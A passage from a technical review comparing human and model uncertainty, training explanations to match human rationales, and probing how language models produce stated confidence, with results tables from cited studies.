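An even simpler comparison is label smoothing, which adds the same small amount of doubt to every item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that smoothing could reproduce the overall match to human label distributions. But no amount of smoothing reproduced the ranking of items by how uncertain people were, and learning that ranking took many annotators per item. Human labels therefore contain information about which items people find hard, but this information helps a model predict its own mistakes only if it tends to make them on the same items.

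### Do people and image classifiers doubt the same pictures?

Mendes and colleagues compared human and model uncertainty on three sets of images. CIFAR-10H has about fifty judgements per image, while CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H have roughly four to six. The images in ImageNet-16H have added visual noise. The researchers measured the uncertainty of both people and networks by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and highest when it is spread evenly. They calculated the correlation between human and network entropy for six methods of estimating a network's uncertainty. They also trained the plain network on soft labels made from some of the human annotations.

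| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training, averaged over runs with random parts switched off | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| EUAT (trains for high uncertainty on mistakes) | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble of several networks | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| CALS (adjusts calibration class by class during training) | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Isotonic regression (rescales confidence after training) | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
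| DEUP (estimates uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge) | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Plain training on soft labels | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

Without soft labels, the highest correlations were 0.24, 0.005 and 0.35. The small number of annotators may have contributed to the CIFAR-N result. If 70% of people would choose "cat", the share who do so in a sample of five has a standard error of about 20 points, compared with about 6 in a sample of fifty. But ImageNet-16H has just as few annotators and the highest correlations, perhaps because the added noise makes some pictures much harder than others.

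DEUP's low scores make sense because it is designed to estimate doubt that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and there is no reason to expect people to share those gaps. People know what cats and ships look like, so Mendes and colleagues assume that most human doubt about these pictures comes from the pictures themselves.

The breakdown by difficulty is more relevant to spotting errors. Human and network uncertainty were least correlated on images that people labelled correctly but the network got wrong, where the correlation never exceeded 0.10 for any method or dataset. On images in CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H that both got right, it was between 0.17 and 0.22 for every method except DEUP.

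Soft labels raised the plain network's correlations from 0.22 to 0.34, from near zero to 0.09, and from 0.34 to 0.47. The result for CIFAR-N was still not statistically significant. Even at the highest correlation, a straight-line fit would explain only 22% of the variation in human uncertainty.

The paper's abstract also claims soft labels can improve calibration without reducing accuracy. But its results tables report only correlations with people, with no calibration error or Brier score before and after the change. The experiment showed that soft labels make a network's uncertainty more like people's, but not that they make it a better guide to the network's errors. The log loss results from CIFAR-10H are stronger evidence on that point.

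A correlation of this kind could also miss a curved relationship. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared annotator disagreement with model confidence and with how training progressed on each example, using 29 language-processing models and three datasets. The measures were related, but not linearly or monotonically. More annotator disagreement did not always go with lower model confidence, so rescaling one measure could not turn it into the other.

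A model's confidence is more closely linked to human disagreement when the model predicts individual annotators' answers. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) tested such a model on three datasets of subjective judgements about text and found that its confidence was lower for annotations that differed from the majority. This is useful for modelling minority views, although rare answers are also harder to predict in general.

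### Language models and human uncertainty

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open-weight language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, which continue a text, and half were versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. The researchers calculated each model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the next piece of text, not from confidence the model stated. They estimated human uncertainty from how much people's answers varied or how long people took to respond.

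The correlation between the two was generally weak to moderate. It was clearest on 421 multiple-choice general knowledge questions, which older adults had answered in an earlier experiment, and very weak on opinion questions. Almost no correlation remained when the models had to write their own answers to the general knowledge questions.

Instruction tuning reduced the match with human uncertainty on nearly every measure for the multiple-choice general knowledge questions. It also worsened calibration on many measures, though a few improved on open-ended questions. Calibration and the match with human uncertainty may therefore depend on some of the same things, but this doesn't show that training for human-like uncertainty would restore calibration. Tuning might, for example, damage both by concentrating probability on a single answer.

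Moore and colleagues also measured people's calibration as the average gap between accuracy and confidence on each question. On multiple-choice questions, the gap was 0.21 or 0.23, depending on whether they used response time or the spread of answers as a proxy for confidence. It was 0.45 on open-ended questions. Nobody had asked the people how sure they were, so part of the gap may come from the proxies.

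They conclude that the models tend to be better calibrated than people, since every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure. But that comparison favours the models, because errors can cancel out in ECE but not in the human figure, which adds up the gaps question by question.

The human figures still suggest how much copying people's confidence could worsen a model's Brier score. Suppose a model is exactly as accurate as these people on every question and learns to report their apparent confidence. By the formula for the effect of mixing in expectations, its Brier score would be worse by at least 0.21² (about 0.04) than if it reported its true accuracy. On open-ended questions the difference would be at least 0.20. A real model also gets different questions wrong than people do.

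Human uncertainty was easier to predict from the models' internal activations than from their outputs. Moore and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts human uncertainty from the activations, at each layer of a model. For one model, Gemma 2 9B, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the spread of people's answers, compared with at most 0.32 for measures based on the model's output probabilities. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers fitted only the probes to human data.

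A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about which questions divide people, but not that the model uses this information to estimate its own chance of error. The information could just as well help a model learn to imitate human doubt, much as the human simulator imitates a person's beliefs about the diamond.

A model's uncertainty can also resemble people's when its answers do not. In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) gave ten models 2,998 questions from opinion surveys. Several entropy measures correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or higher in every model. But the models chose the most popular human answer only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 27% for random guessing. The number of answer options may explain part of the correlation, since a longer list allows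 more spread in both people's answers and the model's.

### Mistakes on questions that people find easy

Human doubt is least useful as a training signal on questions that people answer without any doubt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 such questions at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Reviewers kept a starting question only if people could easily solve it and a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

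On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and closely related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8%. One weaker model scored 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

A model trained to match human doubt would report near-certainty on all of these questions. For the best models, that confidence would be only 2 to 4 points too high on average, so they would look well calibrated, but it would not help anyone find the mistakes. Inconsistency between a model's answers might be more informative. Given four attempts, each of the top five models succeeded at least once on every family of related questions, so asking again or rewording the question could often expose an unreliable answer.

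The benchmark does not show how common such questions are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They were looking for gaps between human and machine difficulty, and a random sample of everyday questions would contain fewer of them.

### Model error or human label variation

Some questions have no single right answer. People may disagree about whether a comment is rude because they have different standards, and more information about the comment would not settle the disagreement. In such cases, human disagreement is part of what the model should learn.

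Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, describe two ways to read a language classifier's predicted distribution. It can express the model's confidence that its answer is right, or human label variation, meaning the share of people who would choose each answer. If the model labels a comment 50% "rude" and 50% "not rude", that might mean its answer for that comment shouldn't be trusted, or that both answers are reasonable.

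The two readings need different tests. Researchers check confidence by comparing it with accuracy over many answers, and they check label variation by comparing the predicted distribution with people's answers to each item. Baan and colleagues show that researchers often explain calibration in words that fit both readings. For example, the statement that an event with 70% probability should happen 70% of the time could refer to a person choosing a label or to the model being right.

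They argue that the predicted distribution should represent label variation, and that a separate part of the system should estimate the chance of error. Ordinary training fits a single set of predictions to the labels and doesn't encourage the model to represent uncertainty about those predictions. A separate error predictor could use the predicted distribution, properties of the text, and explanations of the model's decision as inputs.

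Suppose people split 60 to 40 on whether a comment is rude. One model predicts this split because it has learned how people react to such comments. Another predicts the same split because the comment is in an unfamiliar dialect and the model has defaulted to an average. Only the second prediction needs a warning, even though both models give the same distribution.

A Bayesian approach can sometimes distinguish human disagreement from a model's own uncertainty by keeping many versions of the model that all fit the training data. If the versions all predict a 60/40 split, the model has probably learned that people are divided. If some predict 95/5 and others 25/75, the average may still be 60/40, but the model is uncertain about the split. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) combines soft labels with a method of this type and compares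 the resulting uncertainty with annotators' disagreement.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes a stronger case for human labels. It argues that when annotators genuinely disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their labels, and that reducing it to the majority label discards part of the truth. It cites research on politeness in which annotators' demographics affected their judgements, which suggests that many disagreements reflect real differences in perception rather than carelessness.

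Suppose an answer counts as right when it matches the answer of a randomly chosen person. The model's chance of being right is then the share of people who give that answer, so matching human disagreement doesn't make the model less calibrated. If 60% of people call a comment rude, the model should be 60% confident in "rude". Training on the majority label alone would push that confidence toward 100%.

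For survey questions without a correct answer, even this definition of "right" may be unnecessary. In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) studied 38 such questions and compared the models' uncertainty only with how divided people were. They suggest that calibration may be the wrong goal for a model meant to show human-like uncertainty.

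Even for subjective questions, the labels can be unreliable. Baan and colleagues point out that researchers don't know how many annotators are enough, and that it is hard to separate real disagreement from careless answers. Averaging can also misrepresent everyone, as when two equally large groups each agree among themselves but disagree with each other, and the label comes out 50/50.

CIFAR-10H falls between these cases. Each photograph shows a definite animal or vehicle, but 32 by 32 pixels may not contain enough information to identify it. If they don't, no classifier could be sure, and the human votes may be a good estimate of how much doubt is justified. But if the pixels contain a clue that people overlook, training on the votes makes a capable network underconfident. The votes also don't reflect mistakes the network makes because of a texture that people ignore. To find out which case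 applies, developers need to compare the network's error rate with the human votes on images with reliable labels.

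## Training explanations to match human rationales

A soft label shows how many people would call a photograph a cat, but not what in the photograph led them to that answer. People can also mark the evidence for their answer, by outlining the animal in a picture or highlighting the words that make a film review positive or negative. Researchers call such a marking a human rationale, and they have tried to train models to rely on the marked parts. Several of their experiments checked whether this training changed how a model reaches its answers or only changed the measurement that the training targeted. The same question applies to training confidence on human judgements.

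### How explanation regularisation works

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wanted to stop classifiers from relying on patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. They cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model learned that it lowers the risk of return, because the asthma patients in the data had received better care from the start. Using the model to decide who needed care could have endangered patients with asthma.

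Their remedy, explanation regularisation, adds a second term to the training loss. In its general form, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,D\bigl(E(x),\,r\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which penalizes wrong labels. $E(x)$ is an attribution map, in which an attribution technique scores how much each part of the input $x$ contributed to the output. $r$ is the human rationale, $D$ is the distance between the map and the rationale, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. People need to supply rationales only for the training data.

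The version in Ross and colleagues' paper is more cautious. Annotators mark the parts of the input that should not matter, and the loss penalizes the model for being sensitive to them. The attribution technique is the input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input value changes slightly. For a single input with values $x_d$, correct label $y$ and predicted probabilities $p_k$, the two terms are

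$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k + \lambda \sum_d \Bigl(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k\Bigr)^2$$

where $A_d$ is 1 if annotators marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. There is no reward for large gradients on the relevant parts. A classifier that is sure of its answer can have small gradients there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

In one test, Ross and colleagues used tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the pixels at the top. Without a penalty on its gradients, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they penalized gradients in the corners, it learned the other rule instead.

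A harder test used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers penalized gradients inside the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on digits without squares. A network that still relied on the squares could not have scored so well, so the model's behaviour had clearly changed.

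However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, knew exactly which pixels to mark, and used a network with only two hidden layers. They also state that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour *if* the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. This condition is much less certain to hold in most later work, which uses larger networks and other attribution techniques.

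### Guiding attention in the top layer

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether the method changes what a larger language model relies on. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa to label snippets of film reviews as positive or negative, using highlights derived from people's annotations of individual phrases. They repeated each kind of training 15 times from different random starting points.

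BigBird-RoBERTa is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It represents each word as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention weights determine how much a word's new representation draws on each of the other words. Using the top layer's weights for attribution takes little extra computation because the model already computes them.

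Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement with human rationales by applying an AUROC-style score to words. The score is the percentage of cases in which a highlighted word gets a higher attribution than an unhighlighted one, so 50 is chance level.

Ferreira and colleagues included top-layer attention in the training loss, which raised the attention's agreement with the human rationales from 35.6 to 78.6. They then applied techniques that they had not used in training. One of these, DecompX, traces each word's contribution through all the layers of the network, and its agreement with the rationales was 58.5 without guidance and 58.4 with it. The rise in attention agreement is therefore not enough to show that the model learned to rely on the highlighted words.

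| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX to the final label | DecompX without the final step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention in the loss | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Top-layer attention, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Rollout in the loss | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
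| Rollout, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |

ALTI, which also combines contributions across layers, was the only other technique that changed much under ordinary attention guidance. It rose 5.5 points, far less than the 43 points for attention itself.

A model can satisfy the loss in this way because information has already moved between words before it reaches the top layer. Take the review in which the word "Iran" drives the verdict, while people would highlight "disappointed". Suppose that in a lower layer, the representation at "disappointed" comes to consist of 80% information from "Iran" and 20% from its own word, while the representation at "Iran" stays as it was. The top layer then puts 90% of its attention on "disappointed" and 10% on "Iran", which looks very human. But the share of information that comes from "Iran" is

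$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.82$$

Real transformers are more complicated, but the measurements fit this account. Ferreira and colleagues compared attributions with the rationales layer by layer and found that guiding top-layer attention improved the match in the top layer but did not change it in the lower layers.

Attention rollout multiplies the weights of all the layers together, much like the calculation above, so it is harder to make its explanations match human rationales without changing the rest of the network. At first, its score barely rose, from 27.9 to 28.7. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ for the best classification performance, and matching the rationales more closely increased the classification loss, so training produced a model that classified well but explained its predictions poorly.

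They then replaced the weighted sum with a strict limit:

$$\min\; L_{\text{cls}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}} \le b$$

Here $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the distance between map and rationale, and $b$ is close to the lowest value the model reached when trained on the rationales alone. With this limit on rollout, agreement rose for every technique tested. For DecompX without the final classification step, it rose from 57.5 to 81.3. With the same limit on top-layer attention, that figure was 56.8, so a strict limit had little effect on the parts of the network that the technique in the loss did not cover.

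The change in reliance had a drawback, shown by the F1 scores in the next table. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The model was trained only on the film review snippets in the first row.

| Test reviews | No rationales | Top-layer attention in the loss | Rollout, strict limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film snippets | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Movies (full reviews) | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
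| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| IMDB | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Amazon films and TV | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

One model did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews without relying more on the highlighted words, while the other relied on them more and did worse everywhere. The small gains came partly from fewer training runs generalizing badly. Ferreira and colleagues also found that, across individual runs, a closer match to the rationales did not predict better scores on unfamiliar reviews.

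The experiments used one pre-trained model and one task. The researchers think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but this has not been tested. The drop in F1 may also depend on the rationales. For example, if an annotator highlights "funny" but not the "hardly" before it, a model that follows the highlight too closely will get the review wrong.

Knights (2026) reports a better outcome in a newer experiment, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, which trained an image transformer to attend to where people look in photographs. The model's attention rollout moved closer to human gaze than that of a control model trained on gaze maps from the wrong photographs, and its accuracy did not change on three benchmarks. However, the training loss also used rollout, and the experiment did not check the result with a second technique. Another term in the loss kept the network's final representation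 close to the original's, so accuracy would probably have stayed the same even if little except the attention map had changed.

Knights argues that training did more than make the model copy human gaze maps, because the original model attended slightly more to large objects, while the trained one favoured small objects, as people do. Although the loss did not include object size, the gaze maps already contain this preference, so a model that copies them will pick it up. A better test would be to cover parts of the photographs and record how the answers change. The method failed on ResNet-50, an older type of network, where the correlation with human gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

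### Human, irrelevant and random cues

Even when training on rationales improves accuracy, the rationales may not be the reason. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studies models that answer questions about pictures. These models often answer from the question alone. If the answer to most training questions that begin "What sport" is "tennis", a model can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by giving the training and test questions different distributions of answers.

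Two methods had improved results on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points, apparently by making models rely on the right part of the picture. HINT trains a model so that its sensitivity to image regions follows their order of importance in human attention maps. SCR penalizes a model if its correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. Shrestha and colleagues repeated both kinds of training with the human cues, with inverted cues that marked irrelevant regions as important, and with random numbers.

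| Cues used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between cues were not statistically significant. The HINT model with human cues and each of the other HINT models were either both right or both wrong on about 90% to 92% of questions.

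Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss helped by disrupting training, which made the models forget the usual answers to each kind of question. To test this, they dropped the cues and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all possible answers, right or wrong, toward zero. Accuracy was 48.9% when they applied this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data.

Their explanation also accounts for accuracy losses on other data. HINT with human cues lowered accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, it lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model that had learned to use the picture properly should not have lost so much accuracy on either set.

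Human cues did bring the models' attributions somewhat closer to the relevant regions, even though accuracy was no better. Shrestha and colleagues counted how many of a model's correct answers had a most influential region outside the three most relevant ones. With human cues, the share was 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR, and the rates were higher with the other cues. But the measure of influence was the same kind of gradient score that the training had adjusted, so it has the weakness that Ferreira and colleagues later found in top-layer attention.

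Random cues do not always work as well as human ones. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, developed a method in response to these findings and included the random comparison from the start. It combines the usual training on correct answers with four further goals:

- The model should answer correctly when it sees only the important regions.
- It should be unsure when it sees only the unimportant ones.
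- Its attributions to the unimportant regions should be close to zero.
- Its attribution map should match the human one.

They tested the method on questions whose usual answers differed from those in training:

| Dataset | No rationales | VisFIS, human or exact rationales | VisFIS, random rationales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA (photographs) | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
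| VQA-HAT (photographs) | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Random rationales made the models worse than no rationales, so the gains depended on which regions the rationales marked. The best evidence comes from CLEVR-XAI, where a program supplies the exact outlines of the relevant objects, which are cleaner than people would draw. Part of the 7-point gain there did not require rationales, since models trained with random regions hidden and no annotations reached 39.1%.

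On CLEVR-XAI, accuracy rose even though the average agreement between the models' attribution maps and the human rationales fell from 28.8 to 22.7 out of 100, so the method did not work by making explanations look more human. Across about four million individual predictions, Ying and colleagues found that agreement correlated with correct answers only when the map was also faithful, which they tested by hiding regions and measuring the effect on the prediction. For the most faithful maps, the chance of a right answer was about 90% at the highest agreement and about 12.5% at the lowest. For unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. These are correlations, but they suggest that plausibility is useful evidence only after someone has checked faithfulness.

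### Results on other tasks and models

Training text classifiers to match human rationales has given mixed results. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) improved accuracy by 3% on a reading comprehension dataset, but found that matching the rationales as closely as possible was not necessarily the best way to do so. In *REFER* (2023), using more human highlights lowered task performance, and the faithfulness of the explanations had no clear relationship to the number of highlights.

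Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) report the broadest comparison, in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, for tasks such as detecting hate speech and recognizing arguments. For each model and dataset version, they compared ordinary training with training that pushed top-layer attention toward the rationales.

Average F1 over three runs rose in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as often as one would expect if the rationales made no difference. For BERT, the oldest of the models, 83% of the improvements were consistent across resampled runs, compared with 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. In total, about ten of the 56 combinations improved consistently, half of them with BERT.

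The largest benefit that Kamp and colleagues highlight is for BERT on argument recognition. On topics that had not appeared in training, rationales raised its F1 by 14% of the original score, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Explanation regularisation should produce a gain on unfamiliar topics, because a model that uses the structure of an argument depends less on topic words. The comparison was with an unregularised BERT, though, so the gain could reflect the kind of effect that random cues had on visual question answering. The loss was also computed on top-layer attention, and a model can satisfy such a loss without changing which words it relies on.

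Kamp and colleagues also examined whether one can tell in advance which rationales will help. A common measure, sufficiency, compares the probability that a model $M$ gives to the correct label when it sees the full text $x$ and when it sees only the highlighted words $r$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = M(x) - M(r)$$

A value near zero means the highlighted words are enough on their own. Kamp and colleagues expected low values to go with correct answers and with larger gains from training. They found no such pattern, and some models were most likely to be right on the texts with the highest values. This follows partly from the definition, since the difference can be large only if the model gives the correct label a high probability on the full text. The measure is therefore a poor guide to which rationales are worth training on.

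Their results on hate speech suggest that narrow rationales can leave out useful words. Several annotators had highlighted words in each post, and the researchers tried using every word that at least one annotator had highlighted, then only the words that all of them had. The broader set mostly gave better results. The words annotators disagreed on seemed to carry information, just as disagreement about labels does.

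Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained a hate speech classifier with one extra component that predicts which words people highlighted and another that discourages the model from encoding which demographic group a post is about. They also tested the model with two attribution techniques not used in the loss, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Attributions from both matched the human highlights more closely after this training, and the differences between groups shrank.

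The extra component shares its internal representations with the classifier, which may be why the effect extended to other techniques. The classifier's accuracy was 8.9 points higher than BERT's, but part of that difference may come from starting with RoBERTa, a stronger model. Agreement with highlights measures only plausibility, whichever technique is used. It doesn't establish that the attributions are faithful or that the classifier's remaining mistakes are easier to spot.

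### Changing the input instead of the attribution map

Developers can also use a rationale to edit the input, for example by blanking out everything that people consider irrelevant, and then train the model to give the right answer from what is left. Two of the four goals in VisFIS work by editing the input and two by constraining the attribution map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared them separately in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*.

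The researchers pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to each type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the correct label in 95% of the training images. The outline of the clothing served as the rationale. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random, and on images showing only the clothing or only the shortcut.

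Constraining the attribution map raised the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing improved the attribution maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It also produced the clearest shift from relying on the shortcut to relying on the clothing. These figures somewhat overstate how well every method works, because the researchers picked the value of $\lambda$ that gave the best accuracy on the same test images.

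This difference makes sense because a network that sees only the clothing cannot use the coloured square, whereas a constraint on the map leaves the square in place and penalizes only one measure of its influence. When Dembinsky and colleagues applied six attribution techniques to the trained networks, the improvement carried over best to techniques that use gradients, like the one in the loss, and less well to those that cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

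Editing the input worked less well for the colour tint, which covers the clothing as well as the background. The animal classifier with the misleading texture has the same problem. An outline of the dog includes its fur, so the classifier could still use the texture even if the background were blanked out or attributions outside the outline were penalized. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) similarly suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always lie in a particular part of the image. In their experiments, training with experts' outlines helped when the test images differed from the training images, but the gains did not closely follow how well the attributions matched the outlines.

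Faithfulness sometimes fell while the other measures improved. In one setting with a strong background shortcut, training on images of the clothing alone improved both accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but all six attribution techniques scored lower on a test of faithfulness. Training with the full combination of goals had the same mixed effect when the shortcut was a strong corner square. Before this training, the maps pointed at the square, which accurately reflected the badly trained network's behaviour. Afterwards, the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had, so they looked better but described the network less accurately.

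### From explanations to confidence

None of these experiments trained a model to state its confidence in words or numbers, so applying their results to stated confidence is an inference by analogy. Training explanations and training stated confidence are similar in that both push something that accompanies the model's answer, such as an attribution map or a confidence report, toward what people consider reasonable. The rest of the model may or may not change as a result.

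The clearest lesson for confidence training is that training can change the measurement it targets without changing others. If training makes a model state less confidence on questions that people find hard, testers can check whether other signs of uncertainty have changed too. They could sample the answer repeatedly to see how much it varies, or look at the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. As long as the loss did not include these signals, they would serve the same purpose as DecompX did for Ferreira and colleagues.

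However, a negative result means something different for confidence training. Explanation regularisation is supposed to change how a model decides, so it has failed if only the map changes, but confidence training can succeed by changing only the reported confidence. If a model gets 70% of its answers right and has been reporting 95%, teaching it to report 70% makes the report more useful even though its answers vary as much as before. If a second signal, such as this variation, doesn't change, that shows the training affected only the report, and testers must count errors to find out whether the new report is better.

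The comparison with random targets carries over more directly. Suppose the model that always reports 95% answers two equally common kinds of question, getting 80% of one kind right and 60% of the other, and that people expect exactly these accuracies. Developers could train the model on these expectations, or on the same numbers shuffled among the questions. A model can't learn which question will get which shuffled number, so the best it can do with shuffled numbers is report the average, 70%, for every question.

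| Training target | Reported confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% on everything | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled human expectations | 70% on everything | 0.2100 | 0.50 |
| Human expectations | 80% or 60% | 0.2000 | 0.62 |

Training on human expectations improves the Brier score by 0.0725, but training on shuffled expectations improves it by 0.0625. Most of the gain therefore comes from lowering the average confidence, and only the remaining 0.01 comes from what people know about particular questions. Without the shuffled comparison, a developer might credit the whole gain to human judgement. The tests of soft labels against mixup and class averages served a similar purpose.

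The goal of being unsure when the important regions are missing comes closest to a direct test, because it trains the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Ying and colleagues also trained a model on CLEVR-XAI with this as its only additional goal. When they showed it only the unimportant regions, its average confidence fell from 55% to 4%, as intended. But when they showed it only the important regions, which should have been enough to answer the question, its accuracy fell from 49% to 11%. Dembinsky and colleagues found this goal the least reliable of the four on their images. In some settings, it weakened the networks' use of both the shortcut and the clothing.

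The model probably learned to be unsure whenever much of the picture was blank. In training, pictures with blank regions always had a target of maximum uncertainty, so training did not teach the model to distinguish which regions were missing. When Ying and colleagues combined all four goals, the model was also trained to answer correctly on some pictures with blank regions. Accuracy on the important regions alone then rose to 77%, while average confidence on the unimportant regions was 44%, lower than without any rationales but far above 4%.

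By analogy, to keep a language model from hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, its training data would need to include some such questions that the model answers reliably.

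## How a language model produces a stated confidence

When a language model writes "80%", the number may come from an internal estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, or it may just be the kind of number that usually follows such an answer. The stated confidence can be faithful only in the first case, so researchers have started to look inside models for a signal that produces the number.

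### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are the easiest internal signal to compare with a stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 30 open-weight models on eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the rating with the probability the model assigned to that answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135.

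Averaging both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt raised the correlation to 0.48. But much of this came from instruction-tuned models having higher values than base models on both measures. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the averages had a correlation of about zero.

The correlation is weak partly because many models give nearly the same rating every time. If a model rates almost every answer 9 out of 10, its ratings can't track anything. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened the correlation further. Instructing models to reflect their own final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. The ratings can still be useful. In a small test with gpt-4.1-nano, which answered each question 16 times, weighting the votes by stated confidence gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for a majority vote.

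Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of uncertainty, so ratings that correlate weakly with them could still come from some other internal source. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), for example, a very small model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a maths question, yet its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

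Researchers look for such states in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Linear probes, the simple regressions that Moore and colleagues used to predict human uncertainty, can show that the activations contain some information but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, and patching copies activations from one run into another.

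### A signal stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used these tools mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The prompt contains a trivia question and Gemma's earlier answer, followed by a line break. It then asks Gemma to place the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ends with a colon, after which Gemma writes the class.

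The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches that final colon, by going back over the question and answer. Or it might compute a signal as soon as the answer ends and retrieve it later. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the line break without access to the request for a rating that follows. A confidence signal at the line break would therefore support the second account.

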